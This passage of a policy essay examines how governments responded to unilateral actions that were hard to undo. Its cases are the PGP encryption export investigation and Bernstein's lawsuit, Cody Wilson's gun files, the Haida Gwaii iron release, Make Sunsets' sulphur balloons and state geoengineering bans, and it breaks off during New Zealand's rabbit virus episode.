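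The release raised two legal problems. PGP used a patented formula, and the company that sold the formula commercially told Zimmermann he was infringing the patent. More seriously, the Arms Export Control Act made it a felony to export munitions without a licence, and State Department regulations classed strong encryption software as a munition. The regulations plainly covered a disk mailed to Paris, but no court had decided whether an American exported a program by putting it on a network that foreigners could access. Zimmermann said that other people had put PGP on the internet. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that his lawyer, Philip Dubois, said Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement.

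Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993. That September a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, demanded that two software companies hand over records about PGP's international distribution. Both companies said they had no plans to sell the program abroad. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993) reported that people were already using it on thousands of computers around the world. In November 1994 customs officers questioned Zimmermann at an airport near Washington and, by his account, refused his repeated requests for a lawyer. *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (Weise, 1996) reported that he faced 51 months in prison if convicted.

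### Why prosecutors closed the case

The government announced on 11 January 1996 that it would not prosecute "any individuals" over the 1991 posting. The decision also cleared a second suspect, whom the defence lawyers never named. Dubois's *News Release* (1996) reproduces the official statement, in which the government declined to give reasons. The prosecutor, William Keane, had consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

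Keane told *The Washington Post* that the decision meant "no change in law" and that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first". *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996) collected these remarks for the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy activists. Keane did not say whether Zimmermann had committed a crime, whereas prosecutors in Manila admitted that no law fitted the ILOVEYOU worm.

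Dubois offered several guesses. His client might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Or it might have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens were entitled to private communication.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point instead to a printed edition of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program. In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department whether export rules covered the book. The department never answered, and MIT Press published it in March, in a typeface that a scanner could read. A jury might have found it strange to imprison a man for distributing electronically what anyone could mail abroad on paper. But the book cannot have settled the legal question,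 because the government kept treating printed and electronic code differently for years.

Prosecutors most likely dropped the investigation because the evidence was weak and time was short. The act punished only wilful violations, so they would have had to show that Zimmermann knowingly sent PGP abroad or helped someone else to do so. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, a limit that would have expired in June 1996. A member of the mailing list posting as hallam (1996) pointed out the same day that the deadline was close, and that closing the case left the legality of the export rules untested.

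### How the rules changed

Officials regulated encryption largely by key length, measured in bits, and raised the limits in stages. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

| Date | What American exporters could do |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Get quick approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits |
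| December 1996 | Export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or market systems that officials could unlock |
| September 1998 | Export 56-bit products more freely, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and publish free source code after notifying the government |
| July 2000 | Export to the European Union and several other allies without a licence |

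Customers had good reason to want encryption keys longer than 56 bits. Zimmermann (1993) told Congress in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* that a Canadian researcher had designed a $1 million machine that would find a 56-bit key in three and a half hours on average.

In December 1996 the government took civilian encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. President Bill Clinton's memorandum, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cited the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy and the encryption market's importance to the American economy. But according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), exporters still generally needed a licence for every country except Canada, and encryption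 software remained controlled even when it was publicly available. Someone who posted PGP in January 1997 would therefore have faced much the same legal risk as in 1991.

The new rule exempted printed source code, and Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., used the exemption in 1997 to send a book of code abroad. Hoffman (2020), the employee responsible, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that the Commerce Department investigated and then conceded that selling a book was legal. He credits this episode with ending the munitions controls a few months later, but encryption had already been moved off the munitions list, and licensing of electronic code lasted until 2000.

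The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) finally ended the restriction by allowing anyone to post free source code without a review. The publisher only had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of publication. The rule applied to future publication and did not declare the 1991 release lawful.

### Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and, before publishing it, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. Officials answered that he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

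A federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech and struck down the State Department's licensing rules, then the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) compared cryptographers' use of source code to economists' use of graphs. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it also does something, and that a person must also translate source code before a computer can run it.

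The court rejected the licensing system because it gave officials unlimited discretion. They could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the president, and an applicant could not appeal to a court. Fletcher called the holding narrow and said much software is surely not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech. He argued that most people who obtain it want to encrypt their messages and have no interest in the ideas it might convey.

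Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. The White House announced its plan to relax the rules on 16 September 1999, and two weeks later Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which never happened. In 2003 the original judge dismissed the suit because a government lawyer had promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). Phil Karn, who had challenged the different treatment of books and disks, also dropped his case. He had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes", according to *The Applied Cryptography Case*. A different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open how far the government could still regulate it.

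### How much PGP had to do with it

PGP had circulated freely for more than eight years when the government loosened its encryption controls, so its spread alone can't explain the timing. Diffie and Landau emphasize other pressures. The typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad, and the internet had created a large demand for secure commerce. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration announced its own relaxation just before the bill reached the full House, which let it keep the power to change the rules again. The military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, and the continuing lawsuits gave the government a reason to act before the Supreme Court could rule against it.

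Commercial pressure therefore probably mattered most, while the courts affected when and how officials retreated, particularly on source code. PGP mainly showed that encryption software could spread despite the controls. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that criminals would use a government-approved encryption chip when there were so many alternatives, and New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* gives PGP as an example of those alternatives. Zimmermann also supplied a declaration for Bernstein's lawsuit, which Fletcher cited among examples of people the rules had harmed. But Zimmermann had told Congress in 1993 that other people "could have and would have" released such a program. If he was right, PGP hastened the spread of strong encryption by perhaps a few years, and industry would have demanded looser rules without it.

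### Cody Wilson's gun files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student who ran an anti-gun-control group called Defense Distributed, published files for a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times within about two days. On 8 May the State Department sent the group a letter telling it to remove the files while officials decided whether the arms export regulations covered them. Wilson took them down, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

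Defense Distributed asked for a ruling and waited almost two years before suing in May 2015, together with a gun-rights organization. A month later, the department answered that a licence was necessary. The federal trial court refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit, and in September 2016 an appeals court upheld that refusal by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that keeping the rules in place would at worst delay Wilson's publication, whereas suspending them would let him publish files that would stay online forever, even if he later lost the case. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, considered the department's demand a clear case of censorship before publication.

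The government then changed its position while it was winning the case. In a settlement signed in June 2018, it agreed to let the group publish the files and to pay about $40,000 of its costs. Wilson posted them again on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the government's permission. He extended the order in August. The order applied to posting the files on the internet, so Wilson began selling them to American customers and sending them by other means. In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the permission was unlawful because the State Department had neither given Congress the required notice nor adequately explained its change of position.

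The federal government tried again in 2020 with formal rules that moved oversight of most ordinary firearms and their technical files to the Commerce Department. Another judge kept the gun files on the munitions list at the states' request. An appeals court lifted that order in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

Under the Commerce rules, an American needs a licence to post a file online if a machine can use it, with little further work, to make a controlled firearm or its main part. Less complete designs mostly do not need one. Export law does not stop one American from giving a file to another within the United States, but state law may. New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute printable gun files to people without a manufacturer's licence, and Defense Distributed has fought that law in federal courts in two states.

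### The rule on untraceable gun kits

In 2022 the federal firearms agency tightened its regulation of gun-parts kits, which companies had been selling without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the agency to trace about 1,600 guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The new rule classified a kit as a firearm under the Gun Control Act of 1968 if a buyer could readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers of these kits needed a licence and had to put serial numbers on the kits, run background checks on buyers and keep records.

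Defense Distributed joined the companies and gun owners who challenged the rule. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the 1968 law covers at least some kits, which was enough to defeat a challenge to the rule as a whole. Sellers can still argue that the law doesn't cover their particular products.

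The decision covered physical parts but not the files. Regulators can find a company that ships kits and stop its next delivery, but they have much less control over someone who already has a file and a printer.

### Did the first case encourage the second?

Some of the same people took part in both disputes. Hoffman, who had sent PGP's printed code abroad, later helped run a website that published gun files, and he describes Wilson's case under the heading "History repeats itself". Wilson borrowed an argument from the encryption dispute when he sued in 2015, asking why, if code is speech, it should matter that this code is a gun.

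But the argument came from Bernstein's lawsuit, and a dropped investigation gave Wilson's lawyers no precedent to cite. They relied on court decisions about code and on Justice Department memoranda warning that the arms export rules could amount to censorship. One memorandum, about cryptography, dated from 1978, thirteen years before PGP. Wilson's behaviour also doesn't suggest that he expected the government to back down. He took the files off his site when the State Department wrote to him, asked for a ruling, and sued when none came. His political motive was strong enough that he would probably have published the files whatever had happened to Zimmermann.

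Closing the Zimmermann investigation in 1996 may still have helped Wilson indirectly. If a jury had convicted Zimmermann and higher courts had upheld the verdict, Wilson would have had a frightening example to consider, and his lawyers would have had an unfavourable ruling to overcome. The relaxed rules of 2000 also ended Bernstein's case before a final decision, so the constitutional question was still open when Wilson uploaded his files.

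### Why sanctions on publication are weak

A regulator can ground a satellite company by refusing its next licence, as the FCC did with Swarm, but Wilson needed no further permission after his first upload. He achieved his aim within two days, and the government could only make him stop hosting a file that other people already had. The same is true of a developer who releases an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

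Punishment can still deter the next publisher, but the chance of punishing each person is small because anyone with a copy can publish it again, anonymously or from another country. A prosecution also publicizes the file. The Internet Hall of Fame recounts that the investigation made PGP more desirable to internet users. A government could prevent the copying only before publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish.

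The encryption controls did affect people who had something to lose. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls kept strong encryption out of many commercial products sold at home and abroad, because companies did not want to build a weaker version for export. Some hobbyists held back too. Alex Strasheim, whose comment appears in an Anonymous (1996) posting to the Cypherpunks list, thought the policy discouraged "a lot of people" from distributing their code. But a control on publication has to stop nearly everyone who has the file, since one determined person can make it available to everyone else.

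### Two judgments of PGP

Zimmermann's defenders regard PGP as a justified challenge to a bad rule. According to his declaration, human rights groups used it to protect witnesses in places such as Burma and Guatemala. In 1996 an expert panel of the National Research Council, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Unlike He Jiankui and Martin Cline, Zimmermann did not deceive anyone, and it was never clear that he had broken the law.

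Critics can reply that he made a decision for everyone. Encryption also protects criminals and foreign armies, and the public cannot tell how much intelligence the United States lost because the evidence is secret. If one programmer may disregard a rule because he is sure it is harmful, so may a gun activist. Dubois evidently worried about the lesson people would draw, since his announcement of the investigation's closure warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that violators would probably be prosecuted. Bernstein showed that a programmer could ask permission and then go to court, although he waited years and never got a final ruling.

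The defence of PGP seems stronger, mainly because the law was unclear and the benefits of private communication were large. Neither reason applies to someone who breaks a clear rule to release something more dangerous. The relaxation of export rules in 2000 isn't a good argument for ignoring rules either, because Zimmermann could not have known in 1991 that the government would later agree with him.

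## Ocean iron and sulphur balloons: investigations and bans

Iron in the ocean or sulphur in the upper atmosphere can affect people who never agreed to it. In 2012 a company from Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off Canada's Pacific coast, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds at sea. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. Both companies hoped to earn money from geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate or the natural processes that regulate it. Canada opened an investigation into the Haida Gwaii company, and Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets' launches. Apparently neither company has paid a fine.

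### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

Plankton grow slowly in much of the northern Pacific because the water contains too little iron. The village of Old Massett and the American businessman Russ George set up the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation to add some. They expected the extra plankton to feed young salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, for which the company planned to sell carbon credits. In July 2012, a fishing boat spread the iron roughly 300 kilometres west of Haida Gwaii. Jones reported in *Canadian government 'knew about sea fertilizing'* (2012) that the project cost 2.5 million Canadian dollars, more than a quarter of the village's annual operating budget.

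A spokesman for the environment minister said federal staff had met the organizers two months earlier, in May. The staff warned them that depositing iron, even beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, would violate the Canadian Environmental Protection Act unless it was legitimate research. The ministry never received an application, according to CityNews 1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012).

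John Disney, who spoke for the village, replied that at least seven federal agencies had known of the plan. He may well have been right, but their knowledge of the plan did not amount to approval. According to court documents, the organizers had told officials before the release that they had made their own inquiries and did not think the act applied. They therefore went ahead knowing that the responsible ministry considered the release illegal. The ministry seems to have done little between May and July except repeat its view of the law.

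### Whether Canadian law covered the release

Canada is a party to two treaties against dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. It implements them through the Environmental Protection Act, which forbids disposal at sea without a permit. Disney argued that the work was lawful because it took place in international waters. But according to the Government of Canada's *Disposal at sea*, the rules cover Canadians, Canadian ships and anyone who loads the material in Canada, on the high seas as well as near the coast.

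The company had a better defence, that it had not disposed of anything, because it had bought the iron to put it in the water. Both treaties and the Canadian act exclude placing matter in the sea for a purpose other than mere disposal, as long as this is not contrary to the treaties' aims. In 2008 the treaty parties, including Canada, adopted a resolution stating that ocean fertilization falls within the treaties and that countries should not allow it except as legitimate scientific research. Any other fertilization is contrary to the treaties' aims, so the exclusion does not apply.

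The company answered that international resolutions lack legal force, according to a news story reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair. The 2008 resolution could not bind a private company by itself, but prosecutors would have charged the company under the Canadian act and used the resolution only to show the treaties' aims. A court might have accepted this, but it would have had to stretch the word "disposal" to cover the release, using an interpretation that Parliament had never voted on.

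The exception for research would probably not have protected the company. Under a framework that the treaty parties adopted in 2010, officials must assess a project before it can count as legitimate research, and a project that yields direct financial gains cannot qualify. The company had not applied for an assessment, and it hoped to sell carbon credits. The government had a stronger position on fair notice than the Chinese government had in He Jiankui's case, because officials had told the organizers in person that they would be breaking the law.

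### Search warrants and ten possible charges

Environment Canada opened its investigation on 30 August 2012, several weeks before newspapers reported the release. That autumn the treaty parties expressed "grave concern" about the release, according to Maritime Risk International's *Canadian dumping fear*. In March 2013, officers with warrants searched the company's offices, the offices of a seafood producer and the vessel *Ocean Pearl*. CBC's *B.C. village's ocean fertilization experiment probed* (2013) first reported the searches.

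The company asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the warrants aside or declare the alleged offences unenforceable, and to grant an injunction to stop the investigator. Justice Peter Voith dismissed the application in early 2014, which left the company facing as many as ten charges, according to The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*. Voith did not decide whether the release was illegal, because he thought a trial should settle all the issues together. He remarked that profit seemed to have been part of the motive.

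No trial seems to have followed. When Voith ruled, the investigators had not yet sent prosecutors a report, and neither Environment Canada nor the courts appear to have announced charges or a formal end to the case since. It is unclear whether the government doubted its reading of "disposal", lacked evidence or lost interest. Canadian courts have not decided whether the dumping law covers ocean fertilization. The known consequences for the company were its legal fees and the temporary loss of its records, data and samples.

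### The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol

A binding treaty rule would end the argument over whether a resolution has legal force. Governments were already negotiating one when the boat sailed, and they adopted it on 18 October 2013, fifteen months after the release. Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) prohibits countries from allowing anyone to place matter in the sea for a geoengineering activity listed in Annex 4, unless the annex lets them permit it. Annex 4 currently lists only ocean fertilization, which countries may permit only for legitimate scientific research and after assessing the risks.

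The amendment does not forbid methods missing from Annex 4, and the parties would have to add a method before the new rule applied to it. They have been considering several other techniques, including making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The protocol's secretariat, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), describes the annex as a "positive list" of methods that may proceed, which could mislead a company planning a project.

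The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the protocol's parties, or about 36 of a little over 50, must accept it first. It will bind those countries 60 days later, and any other country only after that country accepts it. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* sets out the same procedure for an earlier amendment.

According to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, nine countries had accepted the amendment by 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. At that rate of nine in twelve years, the remaining 27 or so acceptances would take another 36 years. Canada is not among the nine, although the best-known private release took place off its coast. The United States has never joined the protocol, so the amendment would not bind it even after entering into force.

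Until then the amendment is not binding, and governments have to rely on the 2008 resolution and their own dumping laws. The secretariat reminded countries of this problem at the 2025 meeting, and IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* records an appeal for more acceptances. The parties also issued a statement about the growing number of marine projects, including those of private companies. National governments can act without waiting for the amendment. In the United States, a project that puts material into ocean waters may need a permit from the EPA. By July 2025 the agency had issued one for research on removing carbon dioxide.

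### Make Sunsets and the ban that Mexico announced

The London treaties concern the sea, so they offered little help against Make Sunsets, a company that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. In the stratosphere, the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of it there and cooled the planet for a couple of years. Luke Iseman, a serial entrepreneur, got the idea for the company from a science fiction novel about a billionaire, according to Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (2024). For each "cooling credit" it sells, Make Sunsets releases a gram of sulphur dioxide, which it says offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

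In 2022, Iseman released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico. Together they contained less than ten grams of sulphur dioxide, and he did not track them to see whether they reached the stratosphere. The launches became news that December. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the protection of communities and the environment.

Many news outlets reported a ban as already in place. Popular Science published *Mexico bans solar geoengineering tests after US startup's unsanctioned 'science project'*, and DW later wrote that Mexico had "issued a ban" on releases above its territory. In April 2025 the EPA also stated that Mexico had banned Make Sunsets, then admitted its mistake, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

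The EPA's later account, *Frequent Questions* (last updated in August 2026), is much more careful. It says Mexico plans to develop a strategy for a ban but has not finalized any new regulations. The EPA knows of no country that has explicitly banned the deployment of solar geoengineering.

The balloon ban reported in Mexico could not support a conviction or a fine, because the ministry had only announced an intention and a prosecutor needs a rule that was in force at the time of the launch. Aviation or pollution law might cover some releases, as the dumping law may have covered the iron.

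The threatened ban still led Make Sunsets, which used an RV as its office, to leave Mexico, but the company did not stop launching. Within a week of the announcement, Iseman said the company would cease operations in Mexico, as Hiar reported in *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico* (2023), and he described future launches as "indefinitely on hold". The hold lasted about a month, and by February 2023 the company was launching in the United States, where it has worked in Nevada and California.

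### The EPA's demand of April 2025

American law required little of Make Sunsets beyond advance notice. Under a 1972 federal statute on weather modification, anyone who plans to alter the weather or the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth must report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days beforehand. Anyone who fails to report can be fined up to $10,000. NOAA collects the reports but cannot refuse permission. Iseman says the company has filed its reports.

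On 15 April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act and gave it 30 days to reply. The agency asked, among other things, about the altitude of the releases and whether any balloon had burst on the ground. Its head, Lee Zeldin, accused the company of polluting the air and promised "immediate action".

Lawyers doubted that the Clean Air Act was the right tool. Tracy Hester, who teaches environmental law at the University of Houston, called the demand "an odd duck" in SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on "Make Sunsets"*. SRM360 is a non-profit that covers solar radiation modification (SRM), or attempts to reflect sunlight. Hester said that the act did not squarely apply and offered no clear way to regulate the launches, and that NOAA could already obtain the same information. David Bookbinder of the Environmental Integrity Project,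 a group that usually wants stricter pollution control, called the demand "ridiculous". Iseman argued that the EPA's threshold for sulphur dioxide was 100 tons a year and that his largest balloon had carried 3.1 kilograms.

The company answered that it had released about 0.1 tons in total. According to the EPA's July 2025 page *Government Action*, the agency was reviewing whether it had authority to stop the releases, whether Congress would have to grant it, or whether another agency should take over. No order or fine seems to have followed. On the same page, the EPA called the quantity "extraordinarily low". Some American coal plants emit more than 200 times as much sulphur in a day, according to a figure from climate scientist Daniele Visioni.

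In March 2024, Bookbinder and others asked NOAA to require more detailed reports, including reports on American citizens' launches abroad, and to plan for regulation. He worried about a richer successor to Make Sunsets that might put tons of material into the stratosphere without breaking any rule, and told Inside Climate News that Make Sunsets itself was not worth worrying about. Even a successor would need a lot of money, though. At two kilograms per balloon, it would take ten billion balloons to carry as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo released. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) concluded that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

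### The state bans

Since 2023, legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *New UH Law Center Report Offers Safe Permitting Model* (2026). Almost all of them failed, as did a federal bill, the Clear Skies Act, which would have made such activities a crime nationwide. As of July 2026, only three states had outright bans. Tennessee passed the first in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025.

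Tennessee added its ban to the state's air pollution law without a special penalty, so that law's general penalties apply, including civil fines of up to $25,000 a day. Florida's penalties are much harsher. A violation there is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, according to a staff analysis for the Florida Senate. An aircraft pilot faces the same prison term but a maximum fine of $5,000. The Florida House passed the bill by 82 votes to 28, and the governor signed it on 20 June 2025.

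Florida had previously licensed weather modification, and operating without a licence was a misdemeanour. The new law abolished both the licences and the old penalty, so researchers can no longer apply for permission. It also covers cloud seeding, in which operators spray particles into clouds to produce rain or snow. Cloud seeding has local, short-lived effects, and Americans have practised it since the 1940s. Florida's legislators could have banned only solar geoengineering, as bills in Arizona and Montana would have done. Each of those bills passed one chamber and stalled in the other.

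All three bans depend on the purpose of the release. Florida prohibits releasing substances "for the express purpose" of affecting the weather, the climate or sunlight, so a coal plant that emits tons of sulphur as a by-product does not violate the ban, but someone who launches a balloon with two kilograms to cool the climate does. This intent requirement protects ordinary industry from prosecution. It also makes the offence hard to prove against someone who releases sulphur quietly, though easy to prove against a company like Make Sunsets, which advertises its purpose.

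Make Sunsets was probably not the main reason for these laws. Many supporters of the bans believe the unsupported theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals the government sprays on the population. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes most of the bills to such misinformation. Make Sunsets gave legislators a real example to cite, because it had released sulphur to block sunlight.

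None of the three bans covers California or Nevada, so Iseman would face Florida's five-year prison term only if he launched a balloon there. In *Florida cracks down on 'cloud seeding' under new weather modification ban*, FOX 35 Orlando could not identify any past operation in the state or any person under investigation.

### Do the bans mainly burden approved research?

Hester and the lawyer Craig Segall (2026) argue in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that the bans waste public money and frighten off legitimate researchers. They propose that states instead require permits for significant outdoor experiments and keep strict limits on deployment. Policy groups as well as scientists oppose the bans. According to SRM360, the research institute of a conservative coalition in Texas and two other policy groups each published a report against them in 2026.

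Their argument is convincing as a prediction, but the three bans have not yet stopped much research. Nine states had active cloud-seeding programmes in July 2024, and Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana were not among them. The clearest burden so far falls on Florida's publicly owned airports, which since October 2025 have had to send the state monthly reports about suspicious aircraft. The state must also run an email address and an online form for the public to report suspected geoengineering, and officials must investigate the reports that seem to warrant it. The same law in Texas or Utah would end existing programmes.

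Approved researchers are easier to stop than rogue ones, even without a ban. University teams in Britain and Sweden cancelled experiments after campaigners and local groups objected. In April 2024, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City officials halted the work after about 20 minutes, and the council later voted not to let it resume. The Federation of American Scientists cites an SRM360 list of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which researchers completed three. Make Sunsets, by contrast, says it has released more than 200 balloons.

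When the law changes, a two-person company with an RV can move to another state more easily than university scientists, whose institution has a reputation, an ethics office and a fixed address. The threat of prison would therefore deter the scientists more, even though they were already inclined to ask permission.

Tennessee's legislature justified its ban by saying that the risks of large-scale geoengineering to health and the environment are "currently not well understood", the Environmental Law Institute reports. A critic can object that people learn about risks through research, though much of that research needs only computers and laboratories, which the bans do not restrict.

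Other supporters appeal to consent. John Hodgson, a Republican legislator in Kentucky, told AFP that his constituents did not want the government to try to modify sunlight or the weather. A campaigner writing as sayerji, in *Florida Makes History*, called the Florida law "a declaration of atmospheric sovereignty". People who would not use that phrase raised much the same objection when Make Sunsets launched in Mexico without asking anybody. Ileana Garcia, who sponsored Florida's bill, presented it as a response to scientific experiments as well as unregulated activity, according to EHN's *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*.

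Supporters can also point out that approved researchers have not always been open. Alameda's mayor first heard of the cloud experiment from the news. The EPA later publicized documents suggesting that the team hoped to follow it with a test over 3,900 square miles of ocean. Such secrecy is a fair reason to distrust researchers' assurances, though requiring researchers to disclose their plans would address it more directly than a ban.

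The supporters' best argument for Florida's ban may be about timing. A legislature that waits until someone carries out a release cannot punish the first offender, as the Philippines discovered after the ILOVEYOU worm. Critics mock Florida for banning something nobody was doing there, but a state that fears a large release has good reason to create the offence beforehand. This justifies having some rule early, though a permit law with penalties for unlicensed releases would also serve the purpose.

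One American local government has chosen that option. In the summer of 2026 the company Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near Homer, Alaska, surprising residents and officials. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, with just under 60,000 people, passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or the climate to disclose the plan and get permission, or pay a fine. Segall's *Climate Permitting Works* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) states that no government in the world had done this before. That can be true only of climate interventions, because Florida and other states had long licensed weather modification. The borough's law is a reactive rule, so Rainmaker's summer tests remain unpunished.

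Supporters of outright bans have not given up. In the summer of 2026, a group called The GeoFight was raising money, filing lawsuits and campaigning on social media, according to *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026).

### Did either response restrain anyone?

A month after the searches of March 2013, the Haida company asked Environment Canada to return its data and samples so that it could prepare another release that summer, according to the Times Colonist's *Haida readying for second round of iron dumping in ocean*. The company was still committed to ocean fertilization in September, but no second release seems to have taken place. It parted with George in 2013, and it had to prepare without its data while paying for a lawsuit. The investigation may have prevented a second release by making one harder to carry out, though it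 did not persuade the company that it had done anything wrong.

Other countries had blocked George's earlier plans to fertilize the ocean, but he tried again off Canada. Those refusals may have led him to a village that could supply the money and the boat.

Later promoters of ocean iron were more cautious. A Vancouver group called Oceaneos, which for a time employed a former officer of the Haida company, asked Chile for permission to release up to ten tonnes. Chilean scientists objected, and the release does not seem to have happened. Nobody appears to have repeated a private release on the scale of the one in 2012. The unfinished Canadian case may have deterred others. So may the lack of convincing evidence that the iron produced more salmon or stored much carbon, because it is hard for a company to sell credits for a method that most scientists reject.

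There is little reason to think the Canadian case restrained Make Sunsets. Iseman started ten years later, in another country, with a different substance, and faced no dumping law. If he had studied the Haida company, he would have found a long investigation that apparently ended without a charge. He would also have learned that a very small release can attract worldwide attention, which helps a company that needs customers.

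The official responses to Make Sunsets also failed to stop it. After the EPA's demand, Iseman told SRM360 that "grandstanding administrators" would not deter the company, which then had more than 875 paying customers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records launches as recently as February 2026. The total released had grown from less than ten grams in Mexico to more than 140 kilograms, according to SRM360's *Make Sunsets*. The company could reasonably expect no punishment, since it reported its launches and worked where no law forbade them.

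Stardust, a much better-funded company founded in Israel in 2023, is developing its own reflective particles and has said it would deploy them only for governments. In *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable*, Skibba treats the Haida Gwaii release as an early sign of such ventures. Stardust's promise probably owes more to its business plan than to any sanction, because only a government could afford to buy cooling for the whole planet.

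*What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets had enough cash at the beginning of December 2026 to last another 13 months. If the company closes, the EPA's threats may have contributed by discouraging investors, but a shortage of buyers for cooling credits would explain the closure just as well.

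## Rabbit virus and smuggled seeds: illegal acts legalized afterwards

A virus or a seed can multiply, and a government may have no practical way to get rid of it, whereas the sulphur that Make Sunsets releases falls out of the air within a few years. New Zealand, Brazil and India each had this problem between 1997 and 2005, when farmers were using organisms that regulators had refused or not yet approved. All three governments eventually legalized the organism or something very similar, but they differed considerably in how they treated the people who had broken the law.

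### The rabbit virus in New Zealand

Rabbits strip the pasture in dry parts of New Zealand, and a group of farmers and regional councils applied to import a virus that kills them. Peter O'Hara, the deputy director-general of agriculture, refused on 2 July 1997. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), he doubted that the virus would control rabbits well and that anyone was organized to manage it. He did not think it would endanger people or other species. Somebody had apparently smuggled the virus in before he refused.

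The ministry confirmed the disease on a Central Otago farm on 23 August, as Cooke and Fenner recount in a 2002 review. Officials locked down five farms, searched vehicles and closed the airspace over the town of Cromwell. Ministry staff were already saying privately that they could not eradicate the virus, according to the Otago Daily Times' *1997*.

Farmers had bred the virus in captured rabbits, minced the organs in kitchen blenders and spread the mixture on bait. One farmer dribbled it onto ten tonnes of the regional council's rabbit feed, and council staff scattered the feed over more than 1,000 hectares without knowing it carried the virus, according to New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*.

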